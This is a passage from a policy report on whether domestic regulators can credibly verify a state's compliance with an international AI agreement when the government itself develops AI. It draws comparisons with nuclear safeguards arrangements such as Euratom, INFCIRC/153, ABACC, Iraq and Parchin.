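A regulator builds more trust by disclosing an incident before the foreign government has noticed it. The regulator could have stayed silent, so the disclosure is good evidence that it does not hide bad news. The same disclosure is much weaker evidence a week after the victims have traced the attack themselves, because by then a captured regulator would probably admit it too. To earn trust abroad, a regulator would need the right to notify a foreign government directly, with a deadline short enough that the notice arrives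 before the victim's own investigators trace the attack. None of the American bodies described here has a duty to do that.

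## When the government is itself the developer

The reporting duties in American and European AI law fall on companies. If a defence ministry trains its own model, or pays a company to train one in secret, most domestic regulators have no authority over the work. A regulator that did have authority would depend on the ministry's cooperation at nearly every stage.

### The path of a finding

Suppose a state has promised its rival that it will declare every large training run, but its defence ministry conducts one without declaring it. A domestic regulator hears of unusual chip deliveries to a military site and decides to investigate.

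The regulator must establish that the law covers the ministry before it can investigate the ministry's AI work. If the law exempts defence work, the regulator cannot investigate further. Its annual report on the country's AI developers will omit the ministry but still show no violations, and it may be accurate about every developer it covers.

If the law does cover the ministry, the inspectors will need security clearances, and a government agency decides who gets them. It can turn down the regulator's best engineer, or clear two inspectors for a job that needs twenty. Cleared inspectors risk prosecution if they describe what they saw.

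The ministry also controls the site. It can open one hall of a data centre and keep the next one shut because that hall belongs to another secret programme. It can let inspectors read logs that its own staff selected, but forbid them to copy the logs or test the model. Inspectors cannot ask to see a programme they don't know exists.

Even if the regulator finds the run, it may be unable to tell the rival. In the United States, a document that draws on classified information normally takes on the same classification, so classifying the programme in effect classifies the finding too. The regulator can tell ministers and perhaps a committee of legislators, but the rival receives only the summary the government approves, which might be one sentence stating that the year's review of defence programmes is complete.

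| Stage | What the government can withhold | What the rival sees |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The whole project | A clean report about other developers |
| Clearance | Permission for the most expert inspectors to take part | Perhaps the number of cleared staff |
| Access | Buildings, logs and the model | A statement that an inspection took place |
| Classification | The finding and the evidence for it | Nothing, or a late report |
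| Public summary | Sites, dates, totals and disagreements | A sentence or two that it cannot check |

Even a completely honest regulator would struggle to reassure a rival under these conditions. Suppose it finds every breach it can reach and never raises a false alarm, and evidence of a breach has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five stages. The rival then has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of hearing about a breach. A clean report is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the state complied as if it didn't, and would raise a rival's confidence in compliance from 80% to 86%. These invented figures are generous because they treat the stages as independent, when a minister who wants to hide the run may have influence over all five.

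A regulator could limit the damage by publishing how often the ministry refused it access. The number of refusals reveals little about any secret site, and the rival would learn from it that a clean report covers only part of the programme. The law would have to require the figure every year, even when it is zero, so that nobody could quietly drop it.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the American standards body they discuss could turn into "a bespoke, intelligence-community subsidiary" if it handles secret findings badly, and that dangerous capabilities will go unexamined if it avoids secret matters altogether. They suggest that a small group with security clearances should use threat intelligence to improve the tests, without letting the government write them. They also want evaluators to have access to models that developers use only internally, which would matter a great deal for a project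 that never releases anything.

Defence ministries sometimes withhold much more ordinary facts. The Pentagon recently renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two officials, and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. These gaps may only reflect an untidy reorganisation, but they leave a foreign analyst who followed the office through its public pages with less information to compare with next year's.

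### Where AI law stops

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also explicitly excludes AI systems that their makers or users intend "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to companies doing such work as well as to ministries.

The EU AI Act excludes AI used for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this partly on the ground that the EU treaty makes national security each member state's own responsibility. For defence, it also cites public international law as the more suitable framework. That leaves defence AI to agreements between states, and a rival is trying to verify compliance with those agreements.

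The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Mistral sells one model to both banks and the army, the Act still applies to it. The Act would not apply to a model that the French defence ministry trained only for its own use. The ministry would not have to notify the Commission of a large training run, and the EU's AI Office could not check the model on a rival state's behalf.

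The boundary is not entirely settled. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, a future ruling might bring the exclusion into line with earlier European case law, and national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state could not take telecommunications companies' data transfers outside EU law merely by invoking national security. A similar ruling on AI might bring some contractors back under the Act, but it would be less likely to apply to a ministry that trained a model in its own data centre.

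American states cannot regulate the federal government, including its laboratories, without Congress's clear consent. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal sites, including army bases, to obtain its air-pollution permits. Congress changed the law the following year to require such permits, though the president can grant exemptions. Congress could likewise open military data centres to state AI inspectors, but it has not done so.

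State law still applies to companies that work for the Pentagon. California's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that covers the likely contractors but makes little sense for a ministry. A developer may redact parts of its published safety documents to protect national security, but it must describe what it removed as far as secrecy allows and keep the full version for five years. A rival state might therefore learn that something is missing, which it would not learn if the developer did not have to publish at all.

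### The Pentagon's treaty reviews

The US Defense Department already checks its own programmes against arms control treaties. Its *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) sets out the procedure. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment creates a compliance review group for each treaty that needs one and appoints the treaty manager who chairs it. The department's policy office, its general counsel and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff each provide members.

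The groups do much of their work before an activity begins. If a planned test, exercise or research project could reasonably raise a treaty question, the responsible part of the department must first seek clearance. The chair then sends the under secretary a recommendation with reasons, along with any separate views from parts of the department with a stake in the matter. The under secretary decides whether to certify the activity as consistent with the treaty.

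A similar group for an AI agreement could check before a training run whether the state had to declare it. This would probably prevent many accidental breaches and would leave a file that several lawyers and officers had read. But they all work for the Defense Department, and the under secretary who certifies programmes also oversees weapons purchases.

Compliance review takes more steps for special access programmes, which have tighter secrecy than other classified work. The office responsible contacts the officials who oversee those programmes, and one of them coordinates with the compliance review group. The reviewers therefore depend on people whose job includes keeping those programmes secret. The directive requires periodic reports to the under secretary but none to the public.

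The public gets an annual report from a different department, the State Department. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, the law requires the president to report to Congress each April on how the United States and other countries are keeping their treaty obligations. The State Department writes this report with the agreement of the director of national intelligence and after consulting the defence secretary, among others.

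The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) devotes about four of its 51 pages to American compliance. It states that the United States met all its obligations in 2024. It describes the compliance review groups in a single sentence, which omits how many programmes they examined and whether they refused any. According to the introduction, some findings may appear only in secret or top-secret annexes.

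The entries on other countries are more searching. The entry on Burma, for example, separately covers the finding, the conduct that caused concern, the analysis and the attempts to resolve the concern. For most treaties, the US entry simply states that all US activities were consistent with them. When foreign governments formally raised legitimate concerns, the United States reviewed the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance", which seems to assume the outcome of the review.

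The most convincing passages concern things that outsiders could check for themselves. International inspectors verified that the United States had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. The State Department also lists the data and inspections it has withheld from Russia since 2023 under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia already knew that the data had stopped arriving, and the department defends withholding the data and inspections as a lawful response to Russian violations.

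Some American readers have not trusted these reports either. *The Folly of the State Department's Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance* (Spring and Dodge 2012), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, denied that the 2012 edition objectively assessed American or foreign compliance. A rival state has no reason to trust a government's assurances about its own conduct more than these readers did.

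Internal approval can also hide a legal dispute. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. Both projects were meant to help the country understand the threat. Officials said the work complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, although some government lawyers had doubts about the bomb. The officials may have been right, but the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations to the convention's other members, so those governments learned of the work from a newspaper and had no chance to judge its legality themselves.

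### Inspectors general and congressional auditors

An inspector general has more distance from the programmes than a compliance review group. Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Defense Department's inspector general has cleared staff and a legal right to the department's records. However, the defence secretary can stop an inquiry into intelligence, operational plans or some other subjects on national security grounds. The inspector general must then tell congressional committees within 30 days, but need not tell the public.

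On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that they received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and that all but two cabinet agencies lost their inspectors general. Agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Someone investigating a secret AI project who was dismissed this way would also lose the evidence, since she could not lawfully have taken copies home.

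Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason for each dismissal, and he had given neither. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes found a violation but refused to reinstate them, because losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. So even before *Slaughter* was decided, the statute could do little more than delay a dismissal and require the president to explain it.

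A rival could see these dismissals, but they were hard to interpret. If a president dismisses 17 inspectors on the same evening, the dismissal of one who was examining a military AI project attracts much less attention than it would alone. No public evidence suggests that anyone planned the 2025 dismissals to hide a particular one, but a government that intended to cheat could use the same method.

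Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss, have a legal right to agencies' records. Under *31 USC 716* (OpenJurist), an agency head has 20 days to answer a formal request for a withheld record. The main difficulty is intelligence work. McClanahan (2020) told a House hearing that Congress agreed the auditors' access needed clarifying but left this to the director of national intelligence, who adopted a severely restrictive reading. McClanahan was arguing for stronger oversight, but the text partly supports him.

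The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) lets the head of each intelligence agency decide what the Comptroller General's auditors may see. Agencies generally withhold information for audits of core work such as collecting and analysing intelligence, and they must not share anything about sources, methods or covert action. They cannot issue blanket refusals, and they must explain any refusal in writing to the auditors and the director's office, but a rival would not normally see that explanation.

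These rules give a government a reason to choose carefully which agency runs a project. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. If it trained a model with money from the national intelligence budget, the agency's own director could decide much of what the auditors saw.

The director of national intelligence would also have unusual influence if an AI agreement used the existing arrangements. Jay Clayton, who holds that post and leads the president's AI task force, would have to agree to the annual compliance report and could revise the rules on auditors' access. A Chinese analyst could reasonably treat the resulting assurances as coming from one source.

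### Whether one project is easier to hold to account

The problem would grow if the United States brought its leading AI work into a single national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a version under direct government control that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match or exceed people at every intellectual task. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the possibility of a world government strengthens the case for several democracies running the first such project together. It also says that countries outside the project should receive credible reassurances that it will not violate their sovereignty.

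A single government-run project would have an advantage for a rival. When several companies train large models, the rival has to ask which of them might break their government's promise and whether that government would know. A government that runs the only project cannot blame a reckless company, and it can order a training run to stop. The chips might also sit in fewer places, where satellites or foreign inspectors could watch them more easily. Nuclear arms treaties are a precedent, since they have long limited forces that governments own and command.

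Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) supplies most of the case against domestic regulators being credible when the government is the developer, although its main concern is concentrated power, not verification. Competing developers have the expertise and motive to expose one another's malpractice, and centralising development in a single project removes that check. It also makes the government and the project less independent of each other. The government could design internal checks, but these would be a matter of policy, so it could reverse them more easily than it could remove a competitor. The paper adds that centralising American development might lead China to do the same, in which case each government would be judging its own project's compliance.

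A single developer is easier to blame once a breach is discovered, but that does not help a rival discover it. Centralisation mostly makes outside inspection and satellite monitoring easier, while mostly weakening domestic checks. A rival with good outside access might therefore prefer one project, and a rival that relied on domestic reports should prefer several companies. Centralisation would also make it easier for the government itself to cheat, which is what a rival fears most.

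These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence, since no state has run a national AI project under an agreement with a rival. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note and concludes only tentatively that centralisation would probably do more harm than good.

The closest American precedent for policing a secret government project is the June 1989 raid on Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where the contractor Rockwell made plutonium parts for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons. Agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency carried out the raid, so one part of the government was investigating another's weapons plant. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. But prosecutors charged no Energy Department official, and a judge released only an edited version of the grand jury's report. Moscow could therefore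 learn that the contractor had broken the law, but not everything the jurors had concluded about the department.

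## How nuclear inspectors treat national regulators

Since the 1960s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation with ties to the United Nations, have had to decide how far to rely on what governments report about their own nuclear plants. Their checks, known as safeguards, are meant to ensure that nuclear material from reactors and fuel plants does not end up in bombs. The rules they follow came out of a long dispute over whether a group of allies could do this checking for itself.

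### Allies who inspected one another

In 1957 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Its own inspectors were to check the members' nuclear plants, and the members kept foreign inspectors out, partly for fear of industrial espionage. The United States accepted this in 1958, when it agreed to supply Euratom with enriched uranium. Sterling Cole, the American who first led the IAEA, fought the decision because he expected other regions to demand the same privilege, starting with a "Latinatom".

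The dispute peaked during negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In November 1966 Soviet diplomats proposed that all such states accept monitoring by the IAEA. The American draft asked only for "international" safeguards, which would have let Euratom do the monitoring in Western Europe. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet negotiator at the time, recalls in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the Soviet side called this self-monitoring. Moscow worried most about West Germany. In April 1967 it was still insisting that the safeguards article mention only the IAEA, according to *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (1967).

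Some American officials thought the objection reasonable. William Foster, who led the US delegation, told President Lyndon Johnson that Euratom's procedures were promising but that Moscow would not accept a system in which American allies inspected American allies. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said on television that he trusted Euratom to prevent abuse. He saw the problem as convincing about 120 other countries, some of which might form small groups and inspect themselves. The complaint was more than Soviet propaganda, since Japan, an American ally, also objected to self-monitoring.

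West Germany and Italy had the opposite worry, that some IAEA inspectors might be Soviet citizens. In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, Bunn (2006), who negotiated for the United States, credits the deputy director of the US arms control agency with the central idea in the American attempt to satisfy both sides. Euratom's inspectors would be like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like the outside accountants who check the books from time to time. West Germany and Italy were not persuaded at first. In March 1967 the United States proposed that the IAEA's own safeguards apply automatically if nobody had agreed within three years on a way to verify Euratom's work, and West Germany refused that as well.

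The deadlock ended with wording that Timerbaev suggested in informal talks. This wording let states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group, although the treaty never names Euratom.

Neither delegation had permission to concede so much, so the Americans reported the draft to Washington as a Soviet one, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. By October 1967, Schaetzel was endorsing the "Soviet" draft to Euratom because it would allow collective negotiation (*Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*). The two powers presented the final text of the article in January 1968.

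This settlement is some evidence that a rival can give weight to an alliance's own findings. The Soviet Union had opposed Euratom since before it existed, yet it accepted a treaty that let the IAEA build on Euratom's work. One reason, according to Timerbaev, is that Soviet officials thought France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want West Germany to have the bomb either, and so had their own motive to watch it. Kydd's work on mediators similarly suggests that a party can more easily believe a checker who shares its fears. But Moscow also had good reason to compromise because it wanted West Germany inside the treaty, and it never agreed to rely on Euratom's findings alone.

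### Watching the inspectors at work

Euratom's members, except France, signed the treaty between August 1968 and November 1969, with West Germany last. They then put off ratifying it until they had safeguards terms they liked, which Bunn says gave them considerable bargaining power. The result was the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), which specialists call INFCIRC/193. Article 3 has the IAEA verify Euratom's findings, partly through measurements of its own, and take account of how effective Euratom's system is. A protocol at the end divides the work:

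- Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA the changes every month.
- Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA how many items its inspectors will check, of what kinds and with what contents. The IAEA uses this to decide whether to attend.
- IAEA inspectors watch Euratom's inspectors instead of repeating their work, wherever watching is enough. They may make unplanned checks of their own if these are essential and urgent.
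- Both organisations normally take samples from the same batches, which they choose at random by a method agreed beforehand.
- Euratom hands over its working papers from the inspections that the IAEA attended, and its reports on the others.

The protocol also limits how much inspecting the IAEA may do at each plant under normal conditions. The limit holds only while Euratom delivers its reports and does its own share of the inspections. If the IAEA thinks Euratom has fallen short, a joint committee must meet as soon as possible to discuss what to do. The IAEA can therefore question the arrangement without first proving that anyone has stolen plutonium.

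Watching an inspection is less thorough than repeating it, because an observer may not notice a rigged instrument. But it tests whether the inspectors work honestly, which is what a rival state doubts about a domestic regulator. An inspectorate that worked honestly only when observed would be taking a risk, since the IAEA chooses which inspections to attend after seeing the inspection plans.

The agreement also eased the German and Italian worry about Soviet inspectors. The IAEA needs the consent of Euratom and the states concerned before it sends a particular inspector, and if Euratom objects, the IAEA must propose someone else. This lets Euratom turn away a suspected spy. Repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, so Euratom cannot reject every inspector without other governments finding out.

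Euratom's inspectors answer to an organisation of several governments, so a Belgian might inspect a German plant. Euratom is therefore not strictly a domestic regulator, but the comparison is still useful because Moscow regarded it as one side checking itself. Moscow would presumably have viewed a regulator under a single government even less favourably.

### Independence from whom

Most states without nuclear weapons deal with the IAEA individually. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), or INFCIRC/153, is the model for their agreements. Paragraph 7 requires the state to run its own system to account for and control nuclear material. The IAEA must be able to verify that system's findings, and must take independent measurements to do so. It must also take "due account" of how effective the system is, and under paragraph 31 it should make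 full use of the state's work and avoid needlessly repeating it.

Nuclear inspectors start with a state's own accounts, even when they suspect the state of cheating, because they cannot check a store at random without a list of what is supposed to be in it. Once the state has reported that a certain container holds 2 kg of plutonium, inspectors can check that container and catch a false report.

Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should consider when deciding how often and how closely to inspect a plant. One factor is the effectiveness of the state's accounting system, including how far the plants' operators are "functionally independent" of it. If the people who keep the national accounts also run the plant, they may cover up their own losses.

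Nuclear inspectors give a national regulator credit for accurate accounts, whether or not it is independent of the government. The paragraph does not mention independence, and nothing in the model agreement concerns who appoints the regulator's head or whether a minister can dismiss her. This is probably because safeguards exist to detect violations by governments, so the drafters did not want the result to depend on an official's willingness to defy one.

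The other measures of effectiveness in paragraph 81 amount to a track record. They include how promptly the state reports, how well its figures match the IAEA's own, and how much material it cannot account for. A regulator becomes more credible each time an outsider repeats its work and gets the same answer.

A good national system is a reason for the IAEA to inspect a plant less, but the model agreement has no provision for replacing inspections with the state's word. For a large plant that handles plutonium, paragraph 80 caps routine inspection at 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. The cap is never lower than 450 inspector-days. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could therefore receive up to 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days a year.

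It also makes little use of publicity, which the favourable view of domestic regulators relies on. Paragraph 5 forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns or share it with other states, except for information its Board needs and summaries approved by the state concerned. A rival government therefore hears the IAEA's conclusion but sees few of the figures behind it. It has to trust the IAEA, and it can do so partly because its own citizens may work there and it may have a seat on the Board.

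Paragraph 19 protects against obstruction by a state. The Board can report a state, ultimately to the United Nations Security Council, if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no material has gone missing. Nobody has to show that the state made a bomb, so officials who deny inspectors access take a risk even if they have nothing to hide.

### A material balance in kilograms

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel that contains plutonium. At its last stocktaking it held 395 kg. Since then it has received 250 kg, shipped 240 kg and measured out 3 kg as waste, so its books should show 402 kg. The staff then measure everything on the site and find 400 kg, in 200 containers of 2 kg each.

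The remaining 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", the model agreement's term for the difference between the books and the stocktaking. It may have an innocent cause, since plutonium sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error. If the combined error at this plant is typically 1.5 kg, a gap of 2 kg is unremarkable.

The state reports all these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then count the items, measure some of them and compare the results with the state's figures and the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The table shows how they might check this plant's accounts.

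| Entry | What the state reports | What inspectors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the last stocktaking | 395 kg | Compare it with the figure they checked last time |
| Received | +250 kg | Compare it with the sender's records |
| Shipped | −240 kg | Compare it with the recipient's records and seal containers before they leave |
| Measured waste | −3 kg | Take samples for a laboratory |
| Amount the books should show | 402 kg | Redo the sum |
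| Amount found at the stocktaking | 400 kg | Count every container and remeasure a random selection |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 kg | Judge whether measurement error could explain it |

Suppose the state secretly removes 8 kg, roughly the plutonium that the IAEA thinks a first bomb might require. If the plant reports its true stock of 392 kg, the gap grows to 10 kg, which measurement error could hardly explain, so the state has to falsify something to hide the removal.

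A state that reports 400 kg of nuclear material in 200 containers could replace four full containers with dummies and keep reporting 400 kg. Anyone who checked only the accounts would not detect the swap. But if inspectors remeasure 50 of the containers, chosen at random, they have a 69% chance of picking at least one dummy. If they remeasure 100, the chance is 94%.

These odds imply that a clean result from 50 containers is about 3.2 times as likely if the state complied as if it cheated this way, assuming that the inspectors never raise a false alarm and always recognise a dummy. A rival that was 80% confident of compliance would become 93% confident after that result, or 98.5% confident after a clean result from 100 containers. Neither increase depends on whether the national regulator is honest, even though the inspectors used its list to draw their sample.

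The state could also take 40 g from each of the 200 containers. Each would then be only 2% short, which a quick measurement through the container wall might miss. Inspectors guard against this by sending a few samples to a laboratory for precise analysis.

The state could also record a delivery of 250 kg as 242 kg, so that the 8 kg of stolen plutonium never entered its books. The sender's records would still show 250 kg, so if the sender were in another country, the state would need that country's help or a mistake in its accounts. Paragraph 81 of the model agreement therefore lets the IAEA consider how far a state's nuclear industry depends on other states when deciding how much to inspect.

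Material accounting covers only plutonium that has been recorded in these accounts or someone else's. An undeclared second plant would not affect the material balance.

### Argentina and Brazil

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), the "Latinatom" that Cole had predicted about thirty years earlier. The two countries were regional rivals with advanced nuclear programmes. Each had built a uranium enrichment plant, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazilian visitors had toured the Argentine plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation had visited the Brazilian plant at Iperó some months later.

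Argentines inspect Brazilian plants for ABACC, and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. The founders also divided control of the system evenly, according to *Afternoon Session*, an account by Marzo, one of the system's Brazilian officials in the mid-1990s. Each country supplies two of the four members of the governing commission, the top post alternates between the countries every year, and each technical area has one officer from each.

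ABACC borrows its inspectors from nuclear organisations in Brazil and Argentina rather than employing them permanently. It tries to pair an expert in safeguards with someone who knows that type of plant. The safeguards expert concentrates on the records and measurements, while the other looks for undeclared changes to the plant. An engineer who has worked in a fuel factory, for example, is more likely to notice a pipe that should not be there.

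*Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reports that ABACC made about 167 inspections and visits in 2023, covering 76 facilities. Inspectors took 741 measurements of nuclear material without opening it, collected 42 samples for laboratories, and applied or replaced 862 seals. Argentina and Brazil also kept their national regulators, which deal with the plants directly, whereas Euratom has no such national layer.

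ABACC's findings are credible to Argentina and Brazil because each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. An Argentine inspector in Brazil has an Argentine employer at home, and Argentina would be the first to suffer from a Brazilian bomb. The same is true of Brazilian inspectors in Argentina. ABACC is therefore a form of inspection by the rival, and is poor evidence that either country would have accepted the other's domestic regulator.

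Marzo recalls that in mid-1990 the technical staff expected an even simpler system, in which each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other country directly, with no joint agency and no international safeguards. The governments then surprised the staff by telling them to negotiate with the IAEA too, and they had to rewrite the whole system to fit INFCIRC/153. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994.

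Gonzalez and colleagues, who work for ABACC, say Argentina and Brazil brought in the IAEA to show the wider world that their programmes were peaceful. Other countries had a further reason to want it there, though this is an inference. Two neighbours that inspect only each other might agree to overlook each other's secrets, and each might hesitate to accuse the other for fear of being accused in return. Argentine inspectors could therefore reassure Argentina about Brazil, but were less able to reassure countries such as the United States or Chile.

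The IAEA can also escalate a violation. ABACC reports breaches to the two governments, one of which would be responsible. The IAEA would refer non-compliance to the Security Council, according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit.

Having two inspectorates leads to a good deal of duplication. The 1991 agreement requires the IAEA and ABACC to reach independent conclusions but also to avoid repeating each other's work, aims that Marzo calls conflicting. IAEA inspectors brought their own measuring equipment from Vienna, and sometimes five or six people from both organisations crowded into a small laboratory that held only a few kilograms of material. Marzo thought the IAEA resisted cooperation because of its difficult years with Euratom. The two bodies later agreed on guidelines for joint work, and Gonzalez and colleagues report a significant improvement.

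The agreement covers military sites as well as civilian ones. Brazil's navy developed the plant at Iperó, so inspectors had to make unannounced visits to a naval base. Marzo mentions practical problems with the military hierarchy and with secret installations nearby, but the inspections went ahead. A defence ministry can therefore admit a rival's inspectors to a sensitive site, at least when it has already decided it does not want nuclear weapons.

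### What Iraq left out of its accounts

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards by the early 1970s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was still there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were using large electromagnets to try to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter.

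INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, made it fairly easy for Iraq to hide undeclared nuclear work. Paragraph 76 limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and to the plant's records. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it thought the state's information was inadequate, but it made no such request in Iraq. At the time, most officials assumed that the IAEA's job was to check the material a state had declared.

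The truth came out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections. That June, an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying the electromagnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had also begun rushing to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel, which would have broken the safeguards outright.

A sceptic can fairly cite Iraq as a case of complete capture, because the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission dealt with the IAEA's inspectors and also ran much of the secret work. But Iraq under Saddam Hussein had no regulator with even formal independence, so the case does not show whether one would have helped. The foreign inspectors would probably have done better with an honest Iraqi engineer to tell them where to look.

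Afterwards the IAEA's Board concluded that existing agreements entitled the agency to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. States that accept an additional protocol, introduced in 1997, must also report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access. The checks for completeness affected Argentina and Brazil early. According to Marzo, the IAEA finished measuring their declared stocks by March 1995 but kept studying old records and visiting sites to see whether the declarations had left anything out. It had recently learned that South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

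### The samples from Parchin

The argument about self-inspection came up again in 2015 over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA suspected Iran had carried out explosive tests relevant to a nuclear weapon in the early 2000s. As part of the diplomacy around that year's nuclear agreement, Iran and the IAEA made a confidential arrangement for examining the site. In August the Associated Press reported, based on a draft of the arrangement, that Iranians would collect the samples themselves. American critics of the nuclear agreement said Iran would be inspecting itself, and Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, said he could not recall a similar concession to any other country.

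The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that the arrangement was technically sound. In September, Iranian technicians wiped surfaces at the site to collect samples. No IAEA inspectors were with them, but the IAEA had set the procedures and monitoring. Amano visited the building, and the IAEA then had the samples analysed.

Critics of "self-inspection" at Parchin were right that it was unusual for the inspectors not to be in the room. But local staff also handle material during ordinary inspections. Under paragraphs 75 and 87 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA watches the operator take samples and obtains duplicates, and its inspectors may not operate the plant. Iran's agreement with the IAEA also provides for independent measurements and observations.

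In December the IAEA reported finding two particles of uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, which was too little to prove that nuclear material had been used at the site. It also said that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals. Iran had collected the samples itself, but they could still count against it because outsiders controlled the procedure and did the analysis.

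Clean samples from Parchin would have reassured hardly anyone, because a site that Iran had cleaned would have produced them whether or not the tests took place. Satellite images had shown Iran demolishing structures and moving earth there since 2012, and the IAEA said that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. The dispute over who took the samples probably mattered less than the IAEA's three years without access to the site.

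### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Nuclear inspectors can work with a regulator they do not trust because they can weigh the material it reports on. Plutonium weighs the same no matter who weighs it, and any that leaves one place must be somewhere else. Little about AI can be checked this way. Inspectors can count chips, but a developer can copy a finished model without anything going missing, and a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one that was not. If outsiders cannot repeat a measurement, they must rely more on the regulator having been honest the first time. INFCIRC/153 was designed to avoid that reliance.

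The other difference is who accepts the inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. Bunn notes that the Soviet Union, which insisted on foreign inspectors in West Germany, refused them at its own civilian plants during the negotiations. It also accepted that France, as a nuclear power, would be exempt.

West Germany complained about this unequal treatment, and in December 1967 Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the resulting agreement follows INFCIRC/153 and repeats its language about the state's own accounting system. But the United States can leave out any site with direct significance for national security, and the IAEA inspects only a few of the rest. Britain, China, France and Russia have voluntary agreements with similar gaps.

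Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets even states without nuclear weapons withdraw material from safeguards for military uses such as submarine reactors, provided they promise not to make explosives with it. They must tell the IAEA how much they have withdrawn but need not reveal anything classified about the project.

The United States and China have never had to let the IAEA check their national accounts of the nuclear material in their weapons programmes. They would be the two main parties to an AI agreement, and each would be asking the other to accept the kind of scrutiny that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require of either.

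## Foreign reliance on regulators in auditing, aviation and data protection

The United States and China keep foreign inspectors out of their nuclear weapons programmes, but in commerce each has had to decide how far to rely on the other's regulators, because Americans buy shares in Chinese companies and Chinese passengers fly in American-built aircraft. The European Union makes a similar decision about American oversight when its residents' personal data goes to companies in the United States.

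The stakes in these fields are lower than in arms control, and the EU is an American ally. A mistake can cause financial losses, privacy breaches or, in aviation, hundreds of deaths, but it does not give another state a lasting military advantage. Still, the governments had to act on what they thought of a foreign regulator by letting share trading, flights and data transfers continue or by stopping them, and those actions are better evidence of what they believed than their speeches.

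### Chinese companies on American stock exchanges

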